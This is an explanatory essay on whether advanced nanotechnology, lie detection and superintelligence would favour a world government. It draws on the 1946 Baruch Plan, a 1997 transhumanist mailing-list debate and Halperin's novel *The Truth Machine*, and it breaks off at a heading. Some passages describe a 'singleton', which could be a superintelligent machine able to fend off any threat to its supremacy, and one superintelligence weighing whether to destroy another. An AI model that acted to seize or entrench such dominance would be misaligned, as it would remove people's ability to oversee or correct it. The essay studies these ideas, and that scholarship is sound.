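# Would advanced nanotechnology, mind-reading and superintelligence make a world government more workable or less?

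## What is being asked, and the ideas needed to follow it

A world government is a political authority with final power to make and enforce rules over the whole Earth. None has ever existed. The United Nations falls well short because any of the five permanent members of its Security Council can veto action to punish a state, including itself. Campaigners for world government have mostly wanted it as a way to end war. In the 1990s a few writers on future technology considered it for a different reason. They expected machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, feared that a handful of people could use them to destroy the world, and wondered whether only a global authority could prevent this. Nick Bostrom, then a doctoral student of philosophy in London, started a dispute in August 1997 when he raised the problem on a mailing list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology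 to change the human condition.

Future technology might make it far easier to watch people, get them to act together and make them obey. The dispute was about whether this would favour a single world authority or leave it with nothing to do.

### Four questions and three costs

A "workable" world government can mean one that could be established, one that could run without burdening people more than they would accept, one that would last, or one that would be good to have.

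The answers can differ. Imagine a state that fits every adult with a cheap bracelet that detects, without error, any intention to break the law. The state can dismiss most of its police, so it is cheap to run. It will probably last, since nobody can plan a coup without setting off an alarm. Whether it is good depends on its laws. If they forbid criticism of the ruler, the bracelets make the regime a disaster with no way out. The example also doesn't explain how the state got everyone to wear the bracelets in the first place. Conversely, a federation that nearly everyone would welcome might never form because no great power will disarm before the others do.

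Two more terms describe how power might be distributed in the world. A multipolar world has several independent powers, none of which can overrule the rest. The world has roughly always been this way. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the opposite, a singleton, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world government would be one kind of singleton, and a superintelligent machine could be another.

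The argument depends on the costs of surveillance, coordination and enforcement. Surveillance costs come from finding out what people are doing or are about to do, and include both inspectors' wages and the harm to the watched party when strangers learn its secrets. Coordination costs come from getting many people or states to agree on a common rule and act on it, and include delay and bureaucracy. Enforcement costs come from making an unwilling party comply, and range from small for a burglar to possibly a war for a nuclear power.

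A technology can make one of these tasks easier without making the others easier. A government with a perfect lie detector would know who was guilty, but it would still have to arrest them.

### What the three technologies were supposed to be

"Nanotechnology" now covers much ordinary materials science, but writers in the 1990s used the word for something much more powerful. Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, described machines made to atomic precision, most importantly the "assembler", a device that positions individual atoms. Given a detailed design, some energy and a supply of atoms, an assembler could build almost any structure that chemistry permits, including another assembler. Living cells show that a limited version is possible, since a cell copies itself and makes a broad range of proteins. Bostrom credited the engineer Eric Drexler with the first detailed analysis of a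 practically universal assembler. The first assembler is hard to make because the best tools for the job would be assemblers, which nobody has yet. Nanotechnology is mature once somebody has solved that problem.

The dangers of nanotechnology come from machines that can copy themselves. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, described an accident, known as "grey goo", in which such machines transform the whole biosphere into something else and kill all organic life. He thought military use was the greater threat. He judged that no major nation was likely to wipe out humanity on purpose, but that terrorists or deranged individuals might, as might two powers in a standoff like the Cold War. A year later he added that attack would "perhaps" have a built-in advantage over defence in a world with nanotechnology. If defences keep pace, the police can deal with a small group that has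 an assembler, but if they do not, somebody has to stop every such group before it acts, because a single failure would be catastrophic.

In the 1997 essay, Bostrom defined superintelligence as a system that drastically outperforms the best living humans in every way, from general intelligence and creative science to wisdom and (presumably) social skills. The 1998 definition is slightly weaker, requiring superiority in "practically every discipline". The 1997 definition applies however the system is made, so it covers computer programs, large networks and biologically improved brains. He gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years, or by about 2037.

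Mind-reading is the loosest of the three terms. It means any technique that reveals what a person believes, intends or feels from the brain or the body, including a reliable lie detector. It is different from mind control, which would let a ruler eliminate dissent rather than just find the dissenters and then have to deal with them. The 1997 essay mentions drugs and implanted electrodes as ways to control what people want, and the 2005 note lists both reliable lie detection and mind control as technologies that might help a singleton to form.

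Bostrom expected nanotechnology and superintelligence to arrive close together, whichever came first. The main obstacle to nanotechnology is building the first assembler. If superintelligence came first, a mind better than any human scientist's could presumably solve that problem. If nanotechnology came first, engineers could build a structural copy of an outstanding human brain out of faster parts. Signals in the brain are slow compared with events in an electronic circuit, so the copy would think several orders of magnitude faster than the original. Its makers could also enlarge it by adding neurons and connections.

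In a note, Bostrom conceded that this second argument was very oversimplified. To a mind running a million times faster than a human one, the outside world would seem a million times slower, and a bare copy of a brain would not cope. The argument also assumes that someone can scan a brain finely enough to copy it and knows which details matter. So the step from superintelligence to nanotechnology looks more secure than the reverse. If both hold, small groups would have world-destroying machines for only a short period before anyone had a superintelligence to help catch them, though that might still be long enough for a group to use them.

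### The precedent of 1946

People had much of this argument before, about the atomic bomb. After Hiroshima, American atomic scientists organised politically, and the American Physical Society (APS) quotes the slogan that summed up their aims: "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" It meant that other countries would soon work out how to make the bomb, no army could keep one out, and so only worldwide control would do.

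Some people proposed a full world government. According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Albert Einstein believed in 1945 that war was inevitable as long as sovereign nations possessed great power, and that the United States should entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government. That October, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, he joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts and the novelist Thomas Mann in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World". The theory came from Emery Reves's *The Anatomy of Peace*, published the same year. Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government* summarizes the theory as the view that only law creates peace, and that a world federation could make law that binds individuals rather than governments.

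In a 1947 article quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), Einstein would allow no member of a world government to secede, and he accepted that civil war might result. He also thought world government was certain to come in time, if necessary created by the winner of the next world war. Bertrand Russell's *The Bomb and Civilization* (1945), written within days of Hiroshima, had ended with the hope that one power would emerge from the next world war strong enough to impose peace on everybody else.

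Governments discussed a narrower idea, an authority over one technology. In early 1946 the State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) began with a scheme in which nations promise not to make bombs and inspectors check that they keep the promise. The consultants concluded unanimously that it would not work. Much of the work needed for atomic power is also needed for a bomb, so every country with a power programme would be partway to a bomb. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working. Inspectors who did no research of their own would not know to look for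 a factory that used a process they had never heard of. Experts good enough for the job would not want it, because it consisted of looking for bad faith.

Their answer was to reduce what needed watching. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, and nations would keep the rest. Inspectors would no longer have to guess what a dangerous plant was for, because anyone else who ran one would be breaking the rules. The scheme depended on the physical fact that uranium was indispensable, and the consultants admitted that if clay or iron would serve, protection would be "vastly more difficult". This makes the plan hard to carry over to nanotechnology, because Bostrom's assembler runs on energy and atoms, with no equivalent of uranium for an authority to control.

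Bernard Baruch, President Truman's negotiator, took a harder version to the United Nations on 14 June. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, with no veto to protect them. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working effectively. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first, then considering how to check compliance, and keeping the veto. Neither side showed any inclination to move over the next six months, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

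In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", and the causes they list involve all three costs. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed secrets that the Soviet leadership thought it could not survive losing. A staged handover always leaves one side exposed partway through, and Baruch's first stage was a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Russians' only two cards were American ignorance of their uranium and of their technical progress, and that the plan required them to show both before the game began.

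Enforcement was no better. Time's *The Inflexibles*, written during the negotiations, pointed out that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably refuse the punishment too. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto both sides fought over was probably worthless for the same reason, since the only real sanction was the threat of war, which countries could make without a Security Council vote.

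Cheaper surveillance would have helped the plan. A device that revealed hidden bomb factories and nothing else would have meant that states no longer had to choose between being inspected and being safe. But the leaders on both sides had little wish for a deal. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how Joseph Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. On the American side, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. It tested one in August 1949. Better instruments might have corrected Groves's estimate, but they would not have changed Stalin's mind. The authority proposed in 1946 was never created, so nobody learned whether it could have worked. It is also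 a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, and one large shock might have changed the outcome.

The world got weaker controls instead. The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and from 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency applied partial measures against the spread of weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post that draws lessons from the episode for superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly on a dangerous technology. That seems right for bombs, which require uranium, large plants and, in practice, a state. It is less reassuring if any small group with the right machine could pose the danger.

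### Two ways to read cheap control

If the forecasts of the 1990s come true and it becomes easy to watch, organise and compel people, one intuition is that a single ruler could govern the world. Empires stop growing where it is too hard to know what distant subjects are doing and to make them obey, so if both became easy enough, an empire would not have to stop at any border. Bostrom leans this way in a 2005 note. He writes that better surveillance, including reliable lie detection, might help a singleton to form, and suggests that with such tools one might last for ever, though he allows that wider use of cryptography could make a centralised one harder to set up.

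The rival intuition draws the opposite conclusion from the same forecast. The consultants of 1946 turned to a central authority only after they had given up on inspection. If nations had been able to check one another's promises easily and without revealing their secrets, the consultants would have lost that reason for a central authority, and several powers could have kept an agreement among themselves and punished whoever broke it. Bostrom also allows for this in his note. He imagines a moral code whose followers favor one another. If they can tell who complies and act on it, everyone still outside gains by joining, and the code may spread to the whole world. He counted the result as a singleton, though it would have no ruler.

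## 1986 to 1997: nanotechnology weapons and the first case for a world government

The machines and most of the fears in the 1997 dispute, including grey goo, came from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced the assembler to general readers. Drexler imagined grey goo as artificial "bacteria" that were tougher than real ones and could eat almost anything. They would blow about like pollen and overrun living things within days by copying themselves faster.

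Drexler gave at least as much attention to deliberate use. A self-copying machine multiplies by doubling, and twenty doublings turn one machine into about a million, so the first state to have assemblers could fill an arsenal very quickly. Bombs can only destroy, but tiny machines and artificial intelligence could also infiltrate, seize and then govern a territory.

Rulers have always needed people to do the work, which puts some limit on how badly they can treat their people. A state with obedient machines would not have that need, and Drexler feared that a totalitarian one might get rid of its people. This could happen under a national or a global government, but under a global one there would be nowhere to flee.

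Drexler's answer to hostile replicators was the "active shield", an automatic defence made of nanomachines that would patrol the environment much as white blood cells patrol the body. The shield would have to be in place before an attack, because an attacker that doubles every few minutes or hours would soon outnumber anything built in response. Much of the case for world government depends on whether shields work, because if they do, nobody needs to watch every laboratory and basement. Bostrom reported in 1997 that Drexler believed nanotechnology and intelligent life could coexist stably. Bostrom tended to agree, but worried that civilisation might have to pass through an impossible stage to get there. According to another of Bostrom's posts, Drexler had told him that he played down the darker scenarios in public for strategic reasons.

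### A question for libertarians

Bostrom put the problem to the Extropians, who were especially unlikely to welcome world government as an answer. They were technological optimists, mostly American, and their leading figure was Max More. The Observer (1995) listed "the evils of big government and cellulite" among the things they hoped to see end. According to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), the vast majority were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government.

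They even had a principle against central direction, which is hard to reconcile with world government. A 1997 notice, *Resistance is futile! & other Online notes*, gives the mnemonic for their creed as "BeSt Do It So", in which the last two letters stand for Spontaneous Order. The phrase, which the economist Friedrich Hayek had made popular, describes arrangements such as markets and languages that nobody designs and that work because many people adjust to one another.

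The exchange ran from 18 August to 6 September 1997, under the subject lines *Hanson antiproliferation method?* and *Goo prophylaxis*. The first named Robin Hanson, an economist whose opinion Bostrom particularly wanted. In the opening post, Bostrom asked how to deal with the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He suggested that early nanotechnology might be able to kill all intelligent life on Earth before anyone had settled much of space. "One possible answer, of course, is a world government", he wrote, and asked whether anybody had a better one.

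He had already ruled out the libertarian answer that everyone has a right to own a nuclear weapon. One such weapon could kill more than a million people, and probably more than one person in a million would use it. In a world of nearly six billion people, about six thousand users would each kill a million, enough to kill everyone.

Dan Clemmensen, the first to reply, answered within an hour and a half. He wrote that governments might be able to control nuclear weapons because making them generally takes a large technical base that is difficult to conceal, but that nanotechnology would not need one. The only method of control he could think of was invasive surveillance of the entire population using nanotechnology, and he wasn't sure that even this would help. His reply identified a weakness in the case for a world government, which would have the right to stop secret weapons makers anywhere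 but would still have to find them.

Anders Sandberg thought the search would fail and do great damage in the process. A government trying to contain nanotechnology would face disgruntled experts, industrial spies and "nerds in basements" with the right textbook. Its countermeasures would grow into a police state and might still fail. Controls can only make an attack less likely, and the chance that somebody gets past them grows with population and technical ability. Suppose one person in a billion would release a doomsday weapon, which in 1997 would have meant about six people. A police force that stopped each of them with 99% reliability would still leave a roughly 6% chance that at least one got through. Sandberg preferred several active shields, each slightly different from everyone else's, so that no single trick would defeat them all.

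Sandberg had contrasted ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that makes a good explosive and anyone can buy, with the ingredients of nerve gas, which the authorities watch. Jim McCoy corrected him. American authorities had begun to monitor large purchases of the fertiliser after the Oklahoma City bombing, and anyone with a decent background in organic chemistry could make sarin. McCoy concluded that nuclear weapons were the only weapons of mass destruction that required a large infrastructure. If so, the 1946 plan to own the mines and the dangerous plants suited nuclear weapons, for which it was written, but would have done little about other weapons of mass destruction.

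Another subscriber, YakWaxx, wanted to spread the technology as widely as possible. YakWaxx argued that if one person in a million is a maniac, nearly a million others can work on defences against that person. Under a world government, by contrast, the leaders would hide behind their own shields while everyone else lacked the knowledge to build one. This argument works only if a million defenders can stop one attacker.

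In a post of 20 August, Bostrom suggested that a world authority could be a reformed United Nations, in which countries had influence in some proportion to their real power. He said it would probably waste a few billion dollars a year on bureaucracy, "but so what?" Eric Watt Forste replied that most serious fighting was now in civil wars, and that he saw no reason to think a world government would prevent them. He said governments provoke more disputes than they settle, citing the deaths at Waco, Texas. Bostrom called such cases minor and pointed to the UN's success in stopping the shooting in Bosnia. He added that the UN would not have to be impartial itself if it enforced the rulings of an independent tribunal.

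Forste replied that the UN had helped cause the Bosnian slaughter by enforcing an arms embargo when Serbs controlled most of the organised forces and their equipment. He said that basing votes on national product, which Bostrom had offered as a rough measure of power, would make rich countries the rulers of poor ones and lead to war. He also asked what a tribunal would change if the parties ignored it. Bostrom answered that the UN would enforce the ruling, and that Saddam Hussein could ignore a resolution but not a cruise missile. He now said he wanted a global organisation with legislative powers that "surveils the use of the most dangerous technologies" and keeps them from irresponsible people.

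Cruise missiles work against dictators, but not against Sandberg's nerds in basements unless somebody knows where they are. Bostrom's best answer, in the same post, was modest. He argued that large powers at war will get weapons of mass destruction sooner than small groups will, so an authority that prevented large wars might at least delay the use of destructive replicators until adequate defences existed. This argument supports a temporary arrangement and postpones Clemmensen's problem.

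### One owner for the machines

From 24 August the thread turned to whether defences could work at all. Sandberg had imagined a badly programmed dishwashing machine escaping and turning living things into copies of itself. He thought some people would survive in bunkers and develop a weapon against it. Bostrom called this the "go-hide-in-your-basement solution". He was worried about machines designed to kill everyone, which might pile explosives on top of the bunker.

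Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17 and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence, thought attack would easily beat defence. He argued that the human immune system is vastly more sophisticated than any virus, yet viruses still get through, and that it would stand no chance against a virus as sophisticated as itself. Mark Grant drew the opposite conclusion from biology. Living things have been surrounded by natural nanomachines for billions of years, he argued, so evolution can evidently produce effective personal defences. He added that malicious programmers had not shown that attack beats defence with computer viruses.

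Both were right about the biology. Immune systems keep species going while letting many individuals die. Evolution can tolerate those losses, but that level of protection isn't enough for someone who fears a single fatal outbreak. But most viruses gain nothing by killing their host, so their record is a poor guide to machines that somebody builds to kill.

Sandberg argued from physics that replicators that ate rock would grow slowly, because the biosphere is the planet's main store of high-energy chemicals and rock contains very little chemical energy. He added that sunlight supplies no more than about 1,000 watts per square metre, and that bacteria are already quite good at copying themselves within limits like these. In a second post he asked Yudkowsky for hard calculations and warned that fear makes people flock to an "obvious solution", especially an authoritarian one. Yudkowsky replied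 that Sandberg would have to take his word for it. The first quantitative study, *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* by Robert Freitas, appeared three years later.

Nuclear deterrence works between a few powers because none of them can expect to destroy the others without being destroyed. Yudkowsky argued that if a first strike with nanotechnology had a high enough chance of success, deterrence would fail, and the technology should then belong to a single group. Bostrom agreed and added that the group could be democratic.

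Yudkowsky had asked the day before who would control that group, and suggested that "maybe nanotechnology would give us a perfect lie detector." This is the only mention of mind-reading in these posts. He was asking how subjects could trust whoever held the only assemblers, so the lie detector would test the rulers, whereas a surveillance state would use one to find disobedient subjects. Nobody took up the idea. Sandberg quoted the sentence in his reply, but disputed only the claim that nanotechnology was so dangerous.

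Yudkowsky also suggested that a benevolent libertarian owner would release machines that ended hunger and ageing while keeping everyone away from the molecular level. If the owner were malevolent, he wrote, humanity's only hope would be to use nuclear weapons immediately, since people can survive fallout but not molecular warfare. He insisted that none of this justified one person keeping all the power.

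Bostrom then tried to design a society without a guardian, which he called the "Safe Libertarian Future". Everybody's mind is uploaded to a computer and lives in a virtual world. People may do what they like there, except that the simulated physics does not allow mass murder. A robot works in the physical world and obeys only instructions that a majority of the uploads has agreed on. Bostrom thought this was the only way a nearly complete libertarian society could survive strong nanotechnology for long "without any guardian or international government".

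The scheme still has a world government, because a majority controls the only machine able to act in the physical world. It does remove most of the police work, since the forbidden act is impossible and nobody has to look for people planning it. But setting it up takes force. When another subscriber, den Otter, asked whether people who refused to upload would have to do it anyway, Bostrom answered "Yes." Hal Finney, a programmer, liked the scheme more than most but pointed out that it began with rounding people up to vaporise them, and that many people on the list did not believe an upload would still be them. Bostrom conceded "one point of violation of individual rights".

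Grant objected that a passing alien could smash the computer with a rock, so the uploads would have to control everything around them, and eventually the universe. He thought the "super-UN" that he took to be Bostrom's original plan would have to expand in the same way. In an earlier post he had called this the Borg, after the *Star Trek* species that absorbs everyone it meets. If a nanotechnology catastrophe was possible, he saw only one alternative, the "Armadillos", which were small, heavily armed groups living far apart in deep space. Yudkowsky's *Directive of Evacuation* was a similar plan, under which governments would keep nanotechnology classified until everyone who wished to leave Earth had gone. Bostrom's opponents accepted more of his premise than their tone suggests, since neither plan lets independent people live together on one planet with assemblers in every home.

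### Merge or be destroyed

The earlier argument for one authority was that people need protection from small groups. On 26 August Bostrom began to make a separate argument, that a single power will probably emerge whether or not anyone wants it. Finney had predicted shifting "war zones" between stable regions. Bostrom replied that this assumed the first power with nanotechnology would not win "world dominion", an assumption he found very dubious. When Grant accused him of being on the side of the Borg, he said he was predicting what was likely, without taking sides.

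He made the case over several posts. In order, it runs as follows:

1. Some power will be ahead of the others in nanotechnology.
2. At some point a small technical advance brings a huge military advantage, so the leader can defeat its rivals easily.
3. The leader can quickly rebuild whatever it loses in the war.
4. A rival that survives keeps resources the leader could have had. With one rival, this means half of the part of the universe that anyone will ever colonise. The rival might also attack later.
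5. Trade with the rival is worth less than taking its resources, because the leader could use them to produce whatever the rival would have sold.
6. A leader without ethical objections therefore gains by destroying or disarming any rival that refuses to merge with it.

The conclusion is that several independent nanotechnology powers cannot coexist for long. They negotiate a merger, or the strongest obliterates the others.

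When Bostrom first stated the argument, he granted that the outcome would be different if neither side could be confident that it was the stronger, or if the stronger side had an absolute ethical prohibition on attacking. In his cost-benefit analysis of 31 August, he added the exception of a balance of terror, in which war would annihilate both sides. Elsewhere he accepted that nuclear weapons would keep some deterrent value in the early stages, and that a democratic power might not make perfectly rational decisions.

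The first exception covers more cases than it seems to. Suppose a power would lose everything if its attack failed, and would face no later threat from a surviving rival. If it values resources strictly by quantity, it does better to attack only if its chance of success is above one half, since sharing already gives it half of everything. If it gets 99% of what it wants from its own half of the universe, it should attack only if it is more than 99% sure of winning. Most human governments are surely closer to the second case. Fear of a later attack lowers the threshold, so for them the argument depends much less on the prize in premise 4 than on whether they can trust their rival.

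Carl Feynman, a software engineer, made a similar objection. He argued that rival powers have usually survived because subduing them takes more resources than it yields. Nanotechnology makes conquest easier, along with everything else, so there is less to gain from it. Someone who wants raw materials can get them from the asteroid belt. Bostrom told him to forget about the Earth, because half the universe was at stake.

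Feynman also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that a party that is better at making everything still gains by trading with a weaker one. Bostrom borrowed Finney's answer, that a conqueror takes over its rival's resources rather than losing them. This answer seems right for a superintelligence that can put copies of itself to work on anything it captures. It is weaker for a human state, which would have to rely on people who hate it to run a conquered country.

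### Gunpowder and the atomic bomb

Grant thought this argument was an old one. He invented posts from 1937 and 1337 in which someone claims that the first nuclear power, or the first gunpowder power, could hardly fail to win world dominion. Nobody conquered the world with either. Grant argued that a balance of power soon forms as long as several groups can develop a technology. But he conceded that, unlike in those cases, a single group might now be powerful enough to stop the others' research.

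Bostrom took this up as one of his main reasons. His other main reason was that the stronger side could destroy the weaker one and easily repair any damage it suffered. Yudkowsky added that nanotechnology could subdue an enemy within days, which gunpowder could not. He said we could have used nuclear weapons to do the same, "but we didn't."

Grant disputed that last point, arguing that the early bombs could have devastated the big Russian cities but that taking the country would still have required an infantry invasion. Some Manhattan Project scientists had also undermined the monopoly by passing information to the Soviet Union, because they feared a world with only one nuclear power.

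If Grant is right, the Americans never had the option of conquest, so 1945 does not show what a power would do with that option. If they did have it, as Yudkowsky holds, they chose not to use it, which counts against the prediction that a leading power will use its lead. Either way, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and no world government resulted. The outcome depends on whether the leading power can conquer its rivals before they catch up. Conquest with atomic bombs was too slow because it still required infantry. Yudkowsky's "within days" would be fast enough if true, and Grant's precedents cannot disprove it.

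The leak is harder to dismiss, because a secret monopoly depends on every expert inside it keeping quiet, including those who think the monopoly is the real danger.

### How quickly would assemblers improve?

Feynman made the most detailed objection to Bostrom's premise of a decisive step. The premise fits a world where somebody goes from no assembler to a mature one almost overnight. Feynman expected progress in stages, because stiffer materials allow more precise machines, and only precise machines can assemble stiffer materials. Engineers would start with something like protein, then work up through materials resembling Kevlar, quartz and sapphire before they reached diamond. Each step would take "thousands of genius-years" and produce useful things. By the time anyone had diamond-like weapons, the world would have years of experience of fighting with the earlier kinds.

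Bostrom asked why the steps should take so long, since Drexler had already produced some nice designs. Feynman replied that Bostrom had clearly never done any engineering. The simplest self-reproducing organism he knew of, the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, contains about a million bits of information, roughly as much as a car or a medium-sized program. The first program he knew of that was longer than this, IBM's OS/360, took 5,000 man-years. He said simulation would not remove the difficulty, because there are always surprises in practice. Drexler and his colleague Ralph Merkle had worked for years and designed only a few bearings, a transmission and some other parts. At that rate, he estimated, a complete assembler would take about a millennium.

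Bostrom offered the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules, as a counterexample. People had built a universal computer in it out of repeated parts, with far less than thousands of years of work. Feynman answered that the grid is a perfect world and that one stray cell would wreck such a machine. Grey goo has to survive outdoors, among natural molecules that clog it. If it breaks, on average, sooner than it can copy itself, its population shrinks, however clever the design. Bostrom suggested sealing the delicate parts and running several copies that check one another. His better point was that replicators that worked only inside tanks could still make unlimited military equipment almost for free.

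Feynman was more convincing on the engineering, and Bostrom withdrew one of his claims about Drexler's designs, but the strategic question would remain open even if progress were slow. Feynman argued that a leader would have to sell products or threaten people to pay for the next step, and that either would alert the world. "Companies other than Ford make cars", he wrote. Bostrom replied that a company can sell things without revealing how it made them, and an army can use better computers in secret. He added that the leader would work as hard as its pursuers, and that being one step ahead might bring an enormous military advantage even if the full development took decades. When Damien Sullivan suggested that the labs in second and third place could pool their efforts, Bostrom said they would find it more attractive to join the leader.

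The arguments in this dispute all rest on the assumption that people do the engineering. Bostrom had said that a superintelligence, if it came first, would quickly produce mature nanotechnology, and Feynman answered, "I entirely agree". So the strongest objection to a sudden lead had always depended on people developing nanotechnology before superintelligence arrived, and the two men had in effect agreed that the order of the inventions mattered more than the chemistry.

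Superintelligence appears in these posts mostly as a means of winning. In his analysis of 31 August, Bostrom describes one superintelligence deciding whether to destroy another. Hardly anyone asked whether superintelligence would make a world government easier to run after one side had won. Later writers on technological leads took up the idea of a sudden advantage, along with Feynman's question of how visible progress toward it would be.

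### The case against striking first

Finney agreed with Bostrom that a power without ethical motives would gain by eliminating its competitors, but he thought most people would refuse to kill innocent people all over the world just because they might become competitors. He expected the first laboratories to start work on countermeasures.

Finney gave a fuller argument on 4 September. If ethics sums up long experience of what actions lead to, he argued, the nearly universal condemnation of pre-emptive attack suggests that something is wrong with the reasoning in its favour. His example was the decision of the United States not to attack the Soviet Union after 1945, which led to a Cold War and decades of misery for the Soviet people. Finney thought fifty years of an American peace enforced with nuclear weapons would very likely have been worse. After bombing Japan and then Russia, the Americans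 might have gone on to bomb China, Vietnam or Cuba, and then cracked down on protests at home.

The usual practical objection to conquest is that survivors resent it and eventually strike back. Finney admitted that nanotechnology might leave no survivors, but he still worried about what the conqueror would become. A power that had eradicated everyone else would look for enemies within and, as it spread between the stars, would have to make all its parts rigid and identical to prevent dissent. He called the argument "pretty fuzzy", but he was making a prediction, not just expressing distaste: a regime founded on a first strike will be bad to live under.

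Bostrom replied that traditional ethics developed in very different circumstances and included rules such as not eating pork. He was agnostic about the history, saying that only luck may have prevented a third world war and that an early Soviet defeat might have let the Americans behave well for forty years longer. He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann and Bertrand Russell had both favoured a pre-emptive strike. He agreed that Finney's paranoid conqueror would be very bad, and cited Drexler's fear of states that replace their people. He saw this as another reason to prevent any totalitarian state from getting into a position to strike first.

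He then described a milder route, in which everyone willing to cooperate could join the dominant power. He hoped this would include most of the world, "perhaps excluding some rogue states and possibly China". Those left out would have to cooperate or give up their military power. The coalition would dissolve their armed forces, without exterminating their populations, and make sure they never obtained nanotechnology that could threaten its defences.

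This is much more humane than obliteration, and the nearest the thread came to saying how a world government might form. But it assumes that the coalition can disarm a nuclear power. China had nuclear weapons in 1997, and Bostrom thought such weapons would still deter in the early stages of nanotechnology. The coalition would have to wait until it was far enough ahead to ignore those weapons, and the excluded states would have strong reason to act before then. Grant worried about the coalition's members, predicting that the FBI would demand a back door into everyone's defences and that criminals would soon find it.

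Finney had also said that a power which works with equals gains from their diversity and learns to deal with surprises. Bostrom replied that diversity "can be manufactured". The coalition could design it in later, through independent modules inside a superintelligence or cultural differences in society, without risking its existence or giving up half the universe. That answers Finney if the aim is variety, such as many cultures or many approaches to a problem, but not if the aim is to have somebody who can refuse the coalition. The coalition could presumably take back any independence it granted, and a rival that nobody designed is useful partly because the coalition cannot switch it off.

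### What was left in dispute

On 3 September Bostrom proposed four points on which he thought the list might have reached a "near consensus": nanotechnology would come if research continued; a defensive immune system would have to be global; without such a system, life would soon end if everybody could make their own machines; and a power without ethical motives would gain by eliminating its competitors. Sullivan's reply began "Nope." Feynman said he "utterly" disagreed with the last point and had been quiet only because of an ear infection.

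They disagreed mostly about facts: how long the steps between generations take, whether a leader can hide its progress, and whether designed attackers beat designed defences. In 1997 nobody had the evidence to settle these questions. Bostrom's fourth point was also factual, because it applied only "in the absence of ethical motives", so Finney could accept it and still reject the attack on ethical grounds.

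The moral dispute, which covered both the first strike and forced uploading, was over whether a power may kill or coerce people to remove a danger they have not yet caused. Sullivan's objection was partly moral and partly a prediction that real people would not behave as Bostrom's argument requires. He argued that game theory might recommend genocide, but that evolved morality "may know more than you do", and that rich countries had not exterminated poor ones to get more living space.

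An amendment from Feynman changed the case for world government more than the arguments about conquest did. He pointed out that no large area should lack an immune system, but that there could be several overlapping ones. Bostrom accepted this in his revised list of 4 September, and left open whether the global system would be "unique and monolithic or otherwise". Independent shields could then defend against goo without a single authority, as long as there were no large gaps between them and there was some way to deal with a country that refused to have one.

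## 1996 to today: truth machines and the reading of minds

In his 1996 novel *The Truth Machine*, James Halperin, a Dallas coin dealer, imagined a lie detector that never errs and eventually leads to a world government. A year later, Yudkowsky suggested that nanotechnology might provide a perfect lie detector, but nobody on the list took up the idea.

In the novel, America faces rampant violent crime and terrorists with suitcase-sized nuclear bombs. A new law gives previously convicted violent criminals one trial, one quick appeal and immediate execution. To avoid executing the innocent, the country needs a machine that can detect lies, and a company in Dallas builds it. According to the Dallas Observer's *Nothing But The Truth*, a profile of Halperin, the first machines are bulky and only courts use them. Briefcase-sized models follow for politics, immigration and job interviews, and eventually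 people wear one on the wrist. Countries form a world government partly to fight terrorism, but mostly because leaders who cannot lie can no longer justify separate governments.

That last step assumes that leaders defend national independence only by lying about it. A Norwegian prime minister who sincerely believes that Norwegians do better under their own laws would pass the test and keep Norway independent. The machine would also weaken the case for a common government, since two presidents who could each prove that they meant to keep a treaty would have less need of one. The proof would cover only what they intended on the day of the test, though, and leaders change their minds or lose office. Exposing a leader's bad faith also wouldn't make him sincere, and a truth machine would not have changed Stalin's mind about the bomb in 1946.

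Publishers Weekly's reviewer thought the near-utopia in Halperin's *The Truth Machine* (1996) would be a nice place to live, but found it hard to believe that anyone could reach it so easily.

A harder problem is that the machine could contain a secret exemption. In the novel, its inventor, Pete Armstrong, has programmed the prototype to ignore his own lies, so only he can deceive it. One of Halperin's readers pointed out that scientists would have to certify the machine as accurate, and that nobody could use the machine to check whether those scientists were honest. Outsiders could get round part of this by testing it on volunteers told to lie, but the test would not reveal an exemption for someone who did not take part. A government that relied on a foreign truth machine would have to worry about this, so every major power would presumably want to build its own.

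Halperin had first looked into forming a partnership to build a real truth machine. A neuroscientist friend explained the difficulties, and he estimated that the work would take 25 to 100 years. In September 1998, a subscriber to the *Truth Machine Email List* called Hara Ra (1998) invited people to begin development at once, using brain scans, voice stress and the measurements made by ordinary lie detectors. He expected the consequences to be "profound and mostly beneficial".

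### Who would have to take the test

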